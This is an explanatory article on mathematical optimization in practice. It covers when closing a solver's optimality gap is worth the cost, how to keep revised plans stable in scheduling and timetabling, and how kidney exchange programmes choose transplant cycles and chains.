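A gap smaller than the error in the data can still be worth closing, because an error that affects all plans equally doesn't change which one is best. Suppose one plan looks $2,000 cheaper than another, and then every price turns out 3% higher than forecast. The first plan is still cheaper, by $2,060.

Errors that differ between plans do more damage. A solver looks for the plan with the lowest estimated cost, so it tends to pick plans whose costs the data understate. Suppose 100 plans would each cost exactly $1 million, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of about 0.5%. The plan with the lowest estimate will typically look about 1.25% cheaper than the average, but choosing it saves nothing. Real plans share most of their trips or power plants, so their errors are far from independent and much of the estimated difference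 between them is real.

A company can measure how much a longer solver run is worth by keeping two plans for each of a few dozen past days, one from a short run and one from a long run, and pricing both with the demand, travel times and costs that occurred. If the plan from the long run is cheaper on the solver's data but no cheaper on the real data, the extra search is fitting the errors in the solver's data.

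Setting other tolerances too tightly can also slow a solver. Randall's grid operator had tightened the feasibility tolerance, how far a solution may violate a constraint, from Gurobi's default of 10^-6 to 10^-9 in the model that sets each plant's output. Randall reports that this slowed the solver without meaningfully changing the schedule. Power plants follow their instructions much less precisely than 10^-9.

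The other reason to leave a gap open is to free up time for solving a more faithful model. In his slides for the *ESIG Forecasting/Markets Workshop*, Gurobi's chief executive, Rothberg (2020), remarks that a model rarely solves the "right" problem. For example, manufacturers plan production separately from transport because a combined model would be too hard to solve.

Rothberg's slides also show that solving time can grow much faster than model size. Scheduling power plants in 15-minute intervals instead of hours makes the problem about four times as large, but the solver needed 26 times as long for the first relaxation and 11 times as long to prove a gap of 0.1%. An operator that needs 10 minutes to reach that gap on the hourly model would therefore need almost two hours on the detailed one. With one hour available, it could close the last 0.1% of the hourly model or accept a larger gap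 on the detailed one. For combined-cycle plants, MISO estimated that the better model was worth more than twice as much as the smaller gap.

A solver can report a small gap even when its model has a large error. Most unit commitment software uses a simplified description of the power grid that leaves out voltage and reactive power, which supports voltage but does no useful work. According to *Warm-Startable Progressive Integrality Outer–Inner Approximation for AC Unit Commitment with Conic Formulation* (Dai, 2026), the resulting schedules may not work on the real grid, and repairing them can leave a large optimality gap. A reported gap of 0.1% doesn't include the cost of those repairs.

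Dai solves a more realistic model by alternating between a MIP that chooses the plants and a second problem that checks the physics. The method varies the MIP's gap tolerance and time limit as it runs, because a precise answer to an early, incomplete version of the MIP would be wasted. Dai tested it on grids with 200 and 500 buses, while MISO's network has about 45,000, so operators will probably need simplified models for some time.

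### When a tenth of a percent is worth millions

All of this applies differently to a company that solves a very large problem every day. In an earlier example, a company paid $250,000 a year for extra computing and staff and kept three quarters of the planned saving. The gap reduction needed to cover this cost depends on how much spending the plan controls.

| Yearly spending that the plan controls | Reduction needed to break even |
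|---|---|
| $20 million | 1.7% |
| $200 million | 0.17% |
| $1 billion | 0.033% |
| $14.5 billion | 0.0023% |

The last row is the estimate of MISO's production costs, for which 0.1% is worth up to $14.5 million a year. At that size, paying several engineers to remove a few hundredths of a percent can be reasonable. Tuning is also easier to justify for a model that runs often, because the company pays for it once and benefits on every run. The grid models that Randall describes run hundreds of times a day.

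Solving to a small gap can also be worthwhile for a one-time decision if enough money depends on it and there is no hurry. A utility choosing which power lines to build over the next 20 years can let a solver run for a week. But long-term demand forecasts are usually much less accurate than next-day forecasts, so the utility may gain more by using the week to solve the problem under many different forecasts.

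### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to treat the MIP gap as money lost. Energy Exemplar's own documentation warns that a plan with a 0.5% gap may already be optimal. Part of the gap can come from how somebody wrote the model. Randall gives an example in which the model has to say that a plant produces nothing when it is off. One way is

output ≤ 99,999 × on

where "on" is 1 or 0. The rule is correct, but the relaxation allows fractions, so a plant can produce 100 megawatts while only 0.1% on. If starting the plant costs $10,000, the relaxation counts $10 of it. Replacing 99,999 with the plant's real capacity of 200 megawatts forces the plant to be half on, and the relaxation counts $5,000. The best bound rises and the gap shrinks, although the plan and its cost are the same as before.

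Fixed costs distort the percentage in the other direction. Suppose a delivery company's routes cost $1 million, and its model also includes $9 million of rent and salaries that no route can change. A gap of $20,000 is 2% of the cost of the routes, but the solver reports 0.2% and may stop. Google warns about this effect in its documentation. The company can avoid it by leaving out the fixed costs or setting an absolute tolerance. Penalties for broken rules can inflate the total in the same way. Randall's team split the grid operator's objective into stages, so that the solver minimizes violations first and then cost.

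Percentage gaps are of little use when the objective is close to zero. Suppose a company is minimizing costs minus revenue, with an incumbent of $100,000 and a best bound of −$50,000. The gap is 150,000/100,000, or 150%. The solver then finds a plan at $10,000. The incumbent and bound are now $60,000 apart instead of $150,000, but the relative gap has risen to 600%. If the incumbent reached exactly zero, Gurobi would report an infinite gap. ILOG's manual recommends an absolute tolerance in such cases.

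A gap that looks large can also be worth nothing when the objective must be a whole number. If a plan uses 41 vans and the best lower bound is 40.2, the gap is 2%, but the plan is already optimal because every plan needs at least 41 vans.

Comparing two runs is unreliable when the difference between their results is smaller than the tolerance. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new depot would cut its delivery costs. At a tolerance of 1%, its solver finds a plan for $1,000,000 without the depot and one for $995,000 with it. The best plan without the depot could cost from $990,000 to $1,000,000, and the best plan with it from $985,050 to $995,000, so the depot might save nearly $15,000 or nothing. If the company then reran only the second case with a tolerance of 0.01%, the depot might look better just because the solver had searched longer.

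The word "optimal" in a solver's output is also unreliable. Xpress and CP-SAT label a run optimal when it stops at the gap tolerance, even if the user set that tolerance to 2%. A run that hits its time limit with a gap of 0.05% doesn't get the label, although that is one-fortieth of 2%. Speed tests need the same care, because a solver that takes one minute to reach a 2% gap may be slower, at the same tolerance, than one that takes ten minutes to reach 0.01%.

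### What faster solvers have changed

Solvers keep getting faster. If a time limit ends the run, a faster solver returns a smaller gap and perhaps a cheaper plan. If the gap tolerance ends it, a faster solver finishes sooner, and the company saves money on the plan only if it uses the spare time, as with HIPPO.

Randall's team tested the grid operator's models on hundreds of cases with versions 9 and 12 of Gurobi. The newer version improved running times by 30% to 40% on the slowest models. That is useful, but it would not offset the extra time needed for a much tighter tolerance. In the Livermore researchers' test, solving to a tolerance of 0.05% took more than five times as long as solving to 0.5%.

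The same operator gained far more from better solver settings. Batteries had made its models harder to solve, because what a battery can do in one hour depends on what it did in the hour before. A run took 94 seconds with no batteries, 252 seconds with 75, and 1,216 seconds with 125, about four times the five-minute target. The team cut the worst case to 55 seconds by changing a handful of settings, without changing the model. The figures come from the consultants who did the work, and Gurobi published them on its own site, so they probably describe one of the better results. They still suggest that a company should check its settings before accepting a larger gap or buying new computers.

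Recent solvers can also use graphics processors. Gurobi 13 includes PDHG, a method for linear programs that replaces a few difficult calculations with many simple ones, which these chips do quickly. HiGHS has a related method, PDLP. Both could shorten the linear relaxation, the step that took 26 times as long in the 15-minute model, but the branching remains. If a user chooses PDLP for a MIP, HiGHS ignores the whole-number rules. Its default gap tolerance for PDLP is also looser, at 10^-4 compared with 10^-8 for the older interior-point method.

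Changing solvers can alter the plan as well as the running time. In Randall's comparison of the two Gurobi versions, most of the differences were swaps, in which one generator produced less and others made up exactly the difference. A smaller number were real cost differences within the gap tolerance. Randall's team could therefore show the operator which changes were normal and which it should review before switching. Even if a swap costs the region nothing, the owner of the generator that lost output would want to know why.

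## Revising a plan without upsetting it

A small change in the data can alter a plan even more than a new solver version can. In the summer of 1994 the First District of the US Coast Guard had already published its quarterly schedule for 16 cutters (patrol ships) when one of them, the Sanibel, had to postpone a three-week absence by three weeks. The scheduling software assigns each ship to patrols, maintenance or training week by week and minimizes the hours in transit. Given the new dates, it made 52 major changes (weeks of patrol added to or removed from a ship's schedule), affecting 11 of the 16 ships and 12 of the 13 weeks. Brown, Dell and Wood (1997), in *Optimization and Persistence*, call the new schedule mathematically optimal but "managerially impractical".

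A revised version of the software stayed as close as it could to the published schedule without exceeding its 570 transit hours. It made 11 major changes, five to the Sanibel's schedule, and solved the problem about three times as fast. The schedule with 52 changes may have needed fewer hours, but Brown and colleagues don't give its total, so it is unknown how many hours, if any, the other 41 changes saved. They call this closeness to an earlier plan persistence, and others call it plan stability. According to a review, *Persistence in Complex Systems* (2022), the Coast Guard scheduler was the first work in optimization to take persistence into account.

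### Why the plan jumps when the cost barely moves

A hypothetical delivery company has four drivers and four routes. The table gives the daily cost, in dollars, of sending each driver on each route.

| Driver | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Route 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 111 | 140 | 100 |
| B | 95 | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| C | 92 | 130 | 120 | 80 |
| D | 90 | 130 | 140 | 80 |

The cheapest plan puts driver A on route 1, B on 2, C on 3 and D on 4, for $400. Another plan puts A on route 2, B on 3, C on 4 and D on 1, for $401. Then roadworks raise the cost of sending A on route 1 from $90 to $110. The old plan now costs $420, so the solver switches to the $401 plan, and all four drivers get a new route even though the lowest possible cost has risen by only 0.25%.

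Large problems have far more near-ties than this. In the PJM test described earlier, a single search produced 100 power schedules within 0.1% of the optimum. Unless the objective includes closeness to the old plan, the solver may not return the nearest one. A gap tolerance makes this worse. At 0.5%, the company's solver could have returned the $401 plan even before the roadworks, with no change in the data. Planners can prevent that by giving the solver the current plan as its first incumbent, which it will replace only with a cheaper one.

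If the old plan is still workable, the company can also check whether a revision is worth making. The old plan's new cost minus the best bound is the most that any revision could save. Calculating a new bound usually means solving the problem again. *Mixed-Integer Program Sensitivity Analysis via Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2026) develops a way to reuse information from the original search instead, so a planner could learn quickly that a revision isn't worth making.

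### What a change costs

The drivers' cost table, like most planning models, treats a change of route as free. *The nurse rerostering problem* (Wickert, Smet and Vanden Berghe, 2018) points out that short-notice changes can upset hospital staff's childcare and classes. An airline that reassigns crews may have to pay overtime and fly some of them as passengers to the airport where it needs them, and *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) lists both among the costs of recovery. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* notes that staff must also tell everyone who supplies a crew, aircraft or service about each change, under time pressure.

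Suppliers also bear costs when a plan changes. Kellogg, the cereal company, had already arranged the coming week's raw materials and packaging by the time its planning software ran. On the power grid, switching between nearly equal schedules can move profit from one plant owner to another.

Some contracts set a price for changing a plan. *An approach to the timetabling problem in deregulated railway markets* (2025) models a network manager that collects a fee from each train company, and the fee falls the further the manager moves a train from its requested time. The manager can therefore compare the loss from a change directly with other revenue and costs. Most planners have no such price and must estimate one.

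### Four ways to limit the changes

Write x for the new plan and c·x for its cost. The distance D(x) is the number of "yes" decisions in the current plan that the new one drops, so moving a driver from route 1 to route 2 counts as one change. As a formula,

D(x) = Σ (1 − x_j), summed over every decision j that is "yes" in the current plan

This expression is linear, so an ordinary MIP solver can handle it. Some researchers also count the new "yes" decisions, which doubles the total here.

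| Method | Model | What the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | minimize c·x + λ D(x) | λ, the price of one change |
| Cap | minimize c·x subject to D(x) ≤ k | k, the most changes allowed |
| Cost limit | minimize D(x) subject to c·x ≤ (1 + ε)V | ε, the extra cost allowed above V, the cost of the cheapest revised plan |
| Freeze | minimize c·x, keeping every decision that takes effect before time τ | τ, the end of the frozen period |

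Penalties are common because they can differ by type of change. *Learning-Enhanced Reduce-Repair-Refine-Optimize Framework for Real-Time Train Platforming* (2026) penalizes cancelling a train by far the most, and delaying it, moving it to another platform or changing its route through the station less. ORION's soft bounds on stop positions are also penalties. The penalties can be large. On their main test problems, Wickert and colleagues penalize each change to a nurse's roster by 100 points and each broken ordinary preference, such as a nurse's wish for a day off, by 10 to 30. Their software would therefore break three 30-point preferences to avoid one change.

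The Coast Guard limited the objective to the published schedule's 570 hours instead of (1 + ε)V. Its distance measure added 10 for swapping a patrol with another activity, 1 for swapping maintenance with training, and nothing for changes to the Sanibel, whose schedule had to change anyway.

Kellogg froze most production and packaging decisions for the coming week, and some later ones where materials took longer to arrive. A separate 18-month model was harder to stabilise. Managers found it "nervous" because a new forecast for a few products far in the future rearranged production across months and plants. The planners made it solve five months at a time, fix the first month, then move forward a month. The model could no longer prepare for a surge in demand a year away, but the managers preferred the results. Brown and colleagues write that most modellers eventually fix variables like this,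 and that few are proud of it.

Airlines often leave the later part of the schedule unchanged instead. *Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* (2026) confines all changes to a recovery window, after which the original schedule resumes. It also penalizes assigning an aircraft flights it wasn't due to fly.

### The drivers' example with a penalty and a cost limit

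After the roadworks, the company has four sensible choices. The table shows the cheapest plan for each number of drivers moved. Moving only one driver is impossible because every other route already has a driver.

| Drivers moved | Cheapest plan | Cost above the optimum | Penalties that select it | Cost limits that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $420 | 4.7% | above $7 | $420 or more |
| 2 | $406 | 1.2% | $3 to $7 | $406 to $419 |
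| 3 | $403 | 0.5% | $2 to $3 | $403 to $405 |
| 4 | $401 | 0 | below $2 | $401 to $402 |

Suppose the company decides that moving a driver costs $5 in lost time and goodwill. With λ at 5, the plans score 420, 416, 418 and 421, so the solver swaps A and B and leaves the others alone.

To use a cost limit, the company first solves the problem without regard to changes and finds that V is $401. If it accepts a cost 1.5% above V, the limit is about $407. A second run minimizes the number of changes within that limit and also finds the swap. At 1%, the limit is $405 and three drivers have to move. The second run ignores cost differences below the limit, so it is sensible to add a very small weight on cost to break ties.

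The two methods don't always offer the same choices. If swapping A and B cost $414 instead of $406, no penalty would select the swap. It would beat leaving everyone alone only if the penalty were below $3, and beat moving three drivers only if the penalty were above $11. A cost limit of $415 would still find it. A planner who wants to see every compromise should therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising a cap or cost limit step by step.

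### How much quality the fewest changes give up

In the extreme case, which timetabling researchers call a minimal perturbation problem, the aim is to make a broken plan workable with as few changes as possible. Much of the early work used constraint programming, which fixes decisions one at a time and removes remaining options that would break a rule. It suits this task because the hard part is often finding any workable plan. Other researchers use MIPs. Phillips and colleagues, in a paper on the University of Auckland, searched only the part of the timetable around the fault and widened the search until they found a repair. *Optimal minimal-perturbation university timetabling with faculty preferences* (2020) uses an integer program to reassign teachers when a university adds or cancels classes just before term.

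Lindahl (2017), in *Strategic, Tactical and Operational University Timetabling*, measured how such repairs affect a timetable's quality. He took 21 timetabling problems based on data from the University of Udine, started from the best known timetable for each, and broke it in four ways. He found the repair with the fewest changes, then allowed one more change at a time, up to a limit of 20 changes, and solved each version to optimality. Timetables earn penalty points for flaws such as overcrowded rooms and isolated lectures in a student's day, so a lower score is better.

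Making the timetable workable again took an average of 1.1 changes when one lecture lost its slot and 14.5 when the university lost a whole timeslot. With the fewest possible changes, the median timetable's score was 7% to 232% worse than before, depending on the disruption. A few more changes often recovered much of the loss. One timetable scored 59 (lower is better) before a lecture lost its slot. Changing one lecture brought the score to 183, but changing three brought it back to 59.

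The percentages overstate the damage to nearly perfect timetables, since a rise from 4 points to 68 is 1,600%. When a room closed for a day, extra changes improved nothing in nine of the 21 problems.

Lerouge, Lodi and colleagues (2026) generated 500 production planning problems in *Learning to reoptimize*, each with two to four machines, 30 to 40 products and 30 periods. They then shut down one machine for four or five periods, or the whole plant for one or two. A simple repair rule cancelled the lost production and changed little else. It altered only 4.3% of the machine setups, about eight on average, but the cost of the plan doubled, typically because of unmet orders.

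Lerouge and colleagues then let a solver change up to 10 setups in the first 10 periods of the repaired plan, and any number after that. In roughly ten seconds of computing on 200 problems set aside for testing, the solver cut the cost of the repaired plan by 12.3% when it could choose the changes freely. The cut was 19.7% when a neural network first picked 30 near-term setups likely to need changing and froze the rest. If the original plan cost 100, the repaired plan would cost about 201 and the better revision about 161. Part of the remaining increase is unavoidable because the broken machine can't be used.

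Freezing most of the near-term plan gave a cheaper result because the solver had too little time to search all of it. Plans from the unrestricted search cost on average 16.6% more than the best known revisions, compared with 6.1% for plans from the restricted search. Similarly, Wickert and colleagues report that Maenhout and Vanhoucke got the best results for nurse rosters by re-optimizing only 10% to 30% of a disrupted roster. Planners can therefore often keep a plan stable and still get an answer quickly.

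Another option is to build a plan that rarely needs revising. In one scenario in *Robustness Approaches for the Examination Timetabling Problem under Data Uncertainty* (2023), disturbances made an average of 8.1 timeslots in an ordinary exam timetable unworkable. A quick repair reduced this to 4.5 and a full recalculation to 1.3, but the recalculation could change room assignments so much that teaching staff might reject it. A timetable designed to withstand disturbances averaged 0.03 unworkable timeslots without any repair.

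### When a few percent is worth paying

People bear most of the cost of a change once, but the saving recurs for as long as the plan is in use. A company should make extra changes if

daily saving × days the plan will run > extra changes × cost of each change

In the drivers' example, moving all four drivers instead of two saves an extra $5 a day. For a single day, $2.50 per extra driver moved is unlikely to be worth the confusion. If the roadworks last a year, the extra savings come to $1,250 over 250 working days, and the drivers learn their new routes in the first week or so.

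After a disruption, keeping the plan stable is usually worth more than reducing its cost further, because the revised plan will run for only hours or days and people have little notice. Keeping flights and trains running is also more urgent for airlines and railways than making schedules cheaper. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* quotes an estimate that disruptions cost an airline around 8% of its revenue, which is more than the industry's operating margin in 2025. Only a small part of that can come from imperfect replanning, but an extra percent of crew pay matters little if it keeps more flights running. *Late Train-Crew Rescheduling* (2025) likewise tries to cancel as few trains as possible, partly because staff have to spend extra time returning a cancelled train to its depot.

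Changes are also less disruptive with more notice. A nurse can plan around a new shift a month away but may have to find a babysitter tonight if the shift is tomorrow. A single penalty for all changes is therefore too low for changes to tomorrow's schedule or too high for changes to next month's. Kellogg's frozen week and the cap in the first 10 periods of the production study both apply only to the near future.

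### When stability protects a bad plan

A limit on changes preserves the old plan's faults as well as its strengths. Meier, Stidsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters*. They studied a campus of the Technical University of Munich, where staff want about half of the courses to keep the same hours as the year before. For winter 2025/26, at least 16 sessions had to move. With a cap of 16, the best achievable score for lecturers was 403 (lower is better). With a cap of 30, the most that the campus's planners would accept, it was 324, and with no cap it was 320. Allowing 14 more changes therefore gave lecturers almost the whole benefit, so the planners had little reason to start from scratch.

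Removing the cap entirely improved the best score for students by only 2%. Meier and colleagues stopped each run at a gap of 5% or after eight hours, so the improvement may not be real. In an earlier semester, the tightest caps forced one course into a Friday evening, which students particularly dislike. The researchers had picked that semester's protected courses at random because nobody had recorded which ones mattered, so the example shows the harm that a careless choice of protected decisions can do.

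Several small steps can cause more disruption than one large one. Suppose the delivery company allows two drivers to move each day. On the first day it swaps A and B and pays $406. On the second it swaps B and C and pays $403, and on the third it swaps C and D and reaches the $401 plan. Compared with switching at once, it has made six changes instead of four and spent $7 more over the first two days. With other costs, a cap of two could leave the company permanently on a worse plan, because every swap might raise the cost even though a larger rearrangement would lower it.

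Counting changes from yesterday's plan also hides how much worse the plan has become than one made without a limit on changes. A company can measure this by solving the problem without the limit every month or quarter and recording the difference in cost. If the difference keeps growing, the company can make a large revision at a natural break, such as a new season or term, when people expect their schedules to change.

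Large revisions are sometimes worth making. When the US Army planned to close and realign bases in the 1990s, its software calculated that moving $100 million of spending to an earlier phase would raise savings by $233 million, and Congress approved the change. After the army had published its budgets and the bases had sent in new cost estimates, the software kept larger construction requests within 10% of plan. Brown and colleagues, who describe the case, are wary of research that substitutes consistency with managers' past decisions for optimization, and want the two combined.

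## Kidney exchange: when the last few percent are transplants

A kidney exchange programme's plan lists the patients who will get a transplant, so its optimality gap is measured in patients, whereas a better plan for an airline or a power grid saves money.

Patients with kidney failure need either a new kidney or dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood several times a week. Many have a healthy relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney. But about 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the patient they want to help, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025). Their blood types may be incompatible, or the patient may have antibodies against the donor's tissue. "Highly sensitised" patients have antibodies against most donors. An exchange programme lets patients with incompatible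 donors swap donors with each other.

### Cycles, chains and the matching problem

In a two-way cycle, the donor of pair 1 gives a kidney to the patient of pair 2, and the donor of pair 2 gives one to the patient of pair 1. A three-way cycle works the same way with three pairs. Nobody can sign a binding contract to donate an organ, so hospitals normally operate on everyone in a cycle at once to prevent a donor from backing out after their own patient has received a kidney. *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, 2007) estimates that a three-way cycle takes 9 to 18 doctors and almost six operating rooms. Most programmes therefore limit the length of cycles, often to three pairs.

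A chain starts when an altruistic donor offers a kidney to a stranger. That patient's own donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. The last donor often gives to someone on the ordinary waiting list. Each patient can receive a kidney before their donor gives one, so the operations don't have to be simultaneous and chains can be longer than cycles.

To write this as a MIP, let x_c equal 1 if the programme uses cycle or chain c and 0 if it doesn't, and let w_c be the number of transplants in it. The model is

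maximize the sum of w_c × x_c over all permitted cycles and chains

so that, for every pair and every altruistic donor, the x_c of the cycles and chains that contain them add up to at most 1

Suppose a pool has six pairs and four possible cycles.

| Cycle | Pairs | Transplants |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| b | 3 and 4 | 2 |
| c | 5 and 6 | 2 |
| d | 2, 3 and 5 | 3 |

A greedy method that starts with the largest cycle chooses d. Pairs 1, 4 and 6 then have nobody left to swap with, so the plan has three transplants. The best plan uses a, b and c and has six.

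Finding the best plan is easy if only two-way swaps are allowed, and also if cycles can be any length. Abraham and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard when cycles are limited to length three, so no known method is fast on every large pool. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2016) proved in *Approximation of barter exchanges with cycle length constraints* that even guaranteeing a plan within about 0.14% of the best is NP-hard. This result concerns the worst possible pools. On simulated pools, their two simple algorithms came close to the optimum.

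### How exact methods reached national scale

The difficulty in 2007 was the number of cycles. A pool of 5,000 patients can have 400 million cycles of two or three pairs, and the solver CPLEX ran out of memory on every 1,000-patient pool Abraham and colleagues tried. They instead used column generation, as airlines do for crew pairings, and started from about 400,000 cycles.

They also found a shortcut for proving optimality. Removing the limit on cycle length gives an upper bound that is easy to compute, and the best plan with a limit of three almost always has just as many transplants. Once the relaxation matches that bound, the software can stop looking for more cycles. With these methods, a desktop computer with 1 gigabyte of memory could solve pools of 10,000 patients. The Alliance for Paired Donation, an American exchange, adopted the program in place of CPLEX.

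Exact methods are now normal. *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (2026) notes that programmes in the US, the UK and Europe use integer programming. Researchers are still looking for faster exact algorithms, as in *A Faster Deterministic Algorithm for Kidney Exchange via Representative Set* (2026). Barkel and colleagues used over ten years of processor time to compare the running times of 49 methods on 4,320 artificial pools modelled on British data.

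Under the rule for when to stop a solver, the case for continuing is unusually clear here. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that one transplant is worth $1.1 million, mostly in longer and healthier life. If 71% of planned transplants go ahead, as in the UK, finding one more planned transplant is worth about $780,000. A month of computing at $1 a minute costs $43,200, so a 6% chance of finding one would justify the expense. Patients would be worse off for waiting a month, but solving a pool of realistic size rarely takes nearly that long.

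### What today's programmes maximize

Most programmes rank several objectives rather than only maximizing the number of transplants. They optimize the most important objective first, then each of the others in turn without worsening the results already achieved. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs the UK's national scheme, sets out its rules in *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026). Barkel and colleagues describe Spain's rules.

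| Priority | UK | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most two-transplant exchanges, including those inside a three-transplant exchange | Most transplants |
| 2 | Most transplants | Most separate exchanges |
| 3 | Fewest three-transplant exchanges | Most spare links that allow another exchange if part of one fails |
| 4 | Most two-transplant exchanges inside three-transplant ones | Highest total weight |
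| 5 | Highest total match score | |

The UK puts two-transplant exchanges first because they are less likely to collapse. Suppose pair A can either swap with pair B or join a three-way cycle with C and D that has no smaller swap inside it. A would join the cycle under the Spanish rules but swap with B under the British ones. If each transplant has an independent 90% chance of passing the final tests, and one failure stops the whole exchange, the swap yields 2 × 0.9², or 1.6 transplants on average, and the cycle yields 3 × 0.9³, or 2.2. The swap yields more only if each transplant's chance of passing is below two thirds. If A and C could also swap when D drops out, the cycle's average would rise to about 2.5, and A would join it under the British rules too.

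This calculation ignores the chance that a patient in a failed exchange missed another kidney offer. NHSBT suspends matched patients from the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys until a first laboratory test confirms that the whole exchange is compatible.

In the US, hospitals can use three national platforms: the National Kidney Registry (NKR), the Alliance and one run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS). According to Agarwal and colleagues, all three maximize a weighted number of transplants, and about 90% of the NKR's transplants come from chains. *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* reports that many large exchanges don't fully publish their algorithms, so outsiders can't check how far their plans are from optimal.

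### What one percent is worth in transplants

Abraham and colleagues measured how much a simpler search would lose. They generated ten pools of each size from American data and compared the best plan using only two-way swaps with the best plan using cycles of any length. The second plan is an upper limit on what a three-way rule could achieve.

| Patients in the pool | Transplants, two-way swaps only | Transplants, any length | Shortfall |
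|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 53 | 25% |
| 500 | 258 | 279 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 535 | 561 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5,470 | 5,590 | 2% |

The shortfall is largest in small pools, where a patient has few possible partners. These pools had no altruistic donors. In *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation*, the Alliance's own team estimates that chains with non-simultaneous operations raised the number of exchange transplants by more than 10%.

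NHSBT's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) records 810 transplants from the 16 matching runs between April 2021 and March 2025, or about 200 a year, and states that 71% of the transplants identified went ahead. The software must therefore have identified about 285 a year, or 71 in each run. If its plans fell 1% short, the UK would lose about three planned transplants a year, two of which would have taken place. If they fell 8% short, as in the simulated pools of 500 patients, the UK would lose about 15 transplants a year that would have taken place.

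With 71 transplants in a single run, a 1% gap is less than one transplant. The total must be a whole number, so a solver that has proved its plan to be within 1% of the maximum has usually proved it optimal.

The two lost transplants are also an upper estimate, because a patient left out in January may be matched in April. US exchanges produced about 800 transplants a year, so 1% would be eight.

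### Transplants that fail before surgery

Far more transplants are lost after the software finishes. In the same British figures, about 83 of the 285 transplants identified each year don't happen, usually because someone falls ill or a laboratory test finds an incompatibility that earlier tests missed. Many of the patients affected can try again in a later run, so 83 overstates the permanent loss. Raising the share that go ahead from 71% to 72% would still add about three transplants a year, slightly more than closing a 1% gap would.

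Optimization can help if the model includes the risk that planned transplants fall through. Some researchers maximize the expected number of completed transplants instead of the planned number. Sandholm reported in a talk that planning chains this way roughly doubled the number of successful matches in simulation (summarized in Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*). The result is unpublished and no exchange uses the method yet. Barkel and colleagues point out that the probabilities of failure are hard to estimate, and wrong estimates could lead a model to favour the wrong patients. Another approach is to run laboratory tests on promising transplants before choosing the plan.

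### How often to run the match

The best plan today may also be a poor one for the year. Donors with blood type O can give to patients of any type, while O patients can receive only from O donors. A plan that uses an O donor for an A patient may be optimal this quarter but leave an O patient without a kidney next quarter. Barkel and colleagues describe simulations in which the software penalized plans for using up valuable donors. Learning 20 penalties, one for each combination of blood types, significantly increased total transplants over time compared with optimizing each run separately.

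The time between runs also matters. Waiting lets more pairs join, which gives each patient more possible partners, but some patients become too ill for surgery in the meantime. In simulations on data from two American programmes, frequent matching did not reduce the share of patients who got a transplant, while infrequent matching meant that some easy-to-match patients missed out. The UK runs its match every three months. It might gain by matching more often, but hospitals need 7 to 14 days for the first laboratory tests alone, and NHSBT wants as many transplants as possible completed before the next run.

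Rules about who enters the pool can matter more than either. In the UK, an altruistic donor's kidney may go straight to a high-priority patient on the waiting list instead of starting a chain. NHSBT reclassified how hard patients are to match in 2024, and it told its advisers in 2026 that more altruistic donors had gone to priority patients since then. According to the annual report, 49 of 83 altruistic donors started chains in 2022/23, but only 25 of 61 did in 2024/25. If the share had stayed the same, there would have been about 11 more chains and, at that year's average, about 18 more transplants. That is nine times as many transplants as a 1% gap is worth, although the patients who received those kidneys directly were among those who had waited longest or were hardest to match. Since April 2026, NHSBT has made these direct matches before only two of the four matching runs each year.

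### Hospitals that match outside the pool

The largest measured loss comes from hospitals that never submit their patients to a national pool. Agarwal and colleagues combined records of every American kidney transplant from 2008 to 2014 with data from the three platforms and found that 62% of exchange transplants took place inside a single hospital, without using a platform.

A hospital can get more transplants for its own patients by matching pairs internally, even when this reduces the total number of transplants. Suppose it has two pairs, each with a blood type A patient whose antibodies rule out their type O donor. If the two pairs can swap, the hospital gets two transplants. If it submits them to the platform, each patient has about an 80% chance of a match, so the hospital expects 1.6 transplants for its own patients. But the platform could give each O kidney to an O patient whose A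 donor suits one of the hospital's patients. This makes four transplants in a simplified model, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate just under three from the data.

This waste is directly visible in the records. In their internal exchanges, hospitals gave 22.8% of O donors' kidneys to patients of other blood types, and these patients were almost never highly sensitised. The NKR gave 6.5% of its O donors' kidneys to patients of other blood types, and about half of those patients were highly sensitised.

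Agarwal and colleagues estimate that fixing these problems would add 240 to 500 transplants a year, 30 to 60 times as many as closing a 1% gap on all 800 would add. The estimate depends on their model of how transplants grow with the size of the pool, and the data are more than a decade old. Since then, the Alliance has grown and the NKR has experimented with better rewards for hospitals. The UK avoids most of the problem by letting hospitals match patients locally only after a national exchange has failed because of the other hospital, and only with a panel's approval.

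### Who gets left out

Abraham and colleagues gave an ethical reason for insisting on exact solutions: "any loss of optimality could lead to unnecessary patient deaths". A 1% gap loses an airline some money, but a kidney exchange programme that accepts one transplant fewer leaves a particular person on dialysis. That is hard to justify to the patient when the best plan can be found in minutes.

One weakness in the argument is that a larger plan may leave out people whom a smaller plan would have helped. With two-way swaps only, a programme can always reach the maximum number of transplants without dropping anyone from a smaller plan. Three-way cycles remove that guarantee. For example, replacing a swap between A and B with a cycle through A, C and D adds two patients but drops B, so the programme has to explain to B why the larger total matters more.

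Solving to optimality also doesn't settle who gets a kidney when several plans are equally good. An electricity market makes a similarly arbitrary choice between near-equal schedules, but it can change prices to protect plant owners, and nobody can compensate a patient that way. Barkel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Demeulemeester and colleagues showing that a standard solver is more likely to return some optimal plans than others. A patient's chance of a transplant may therefore depend on software details that have no medical meaning.

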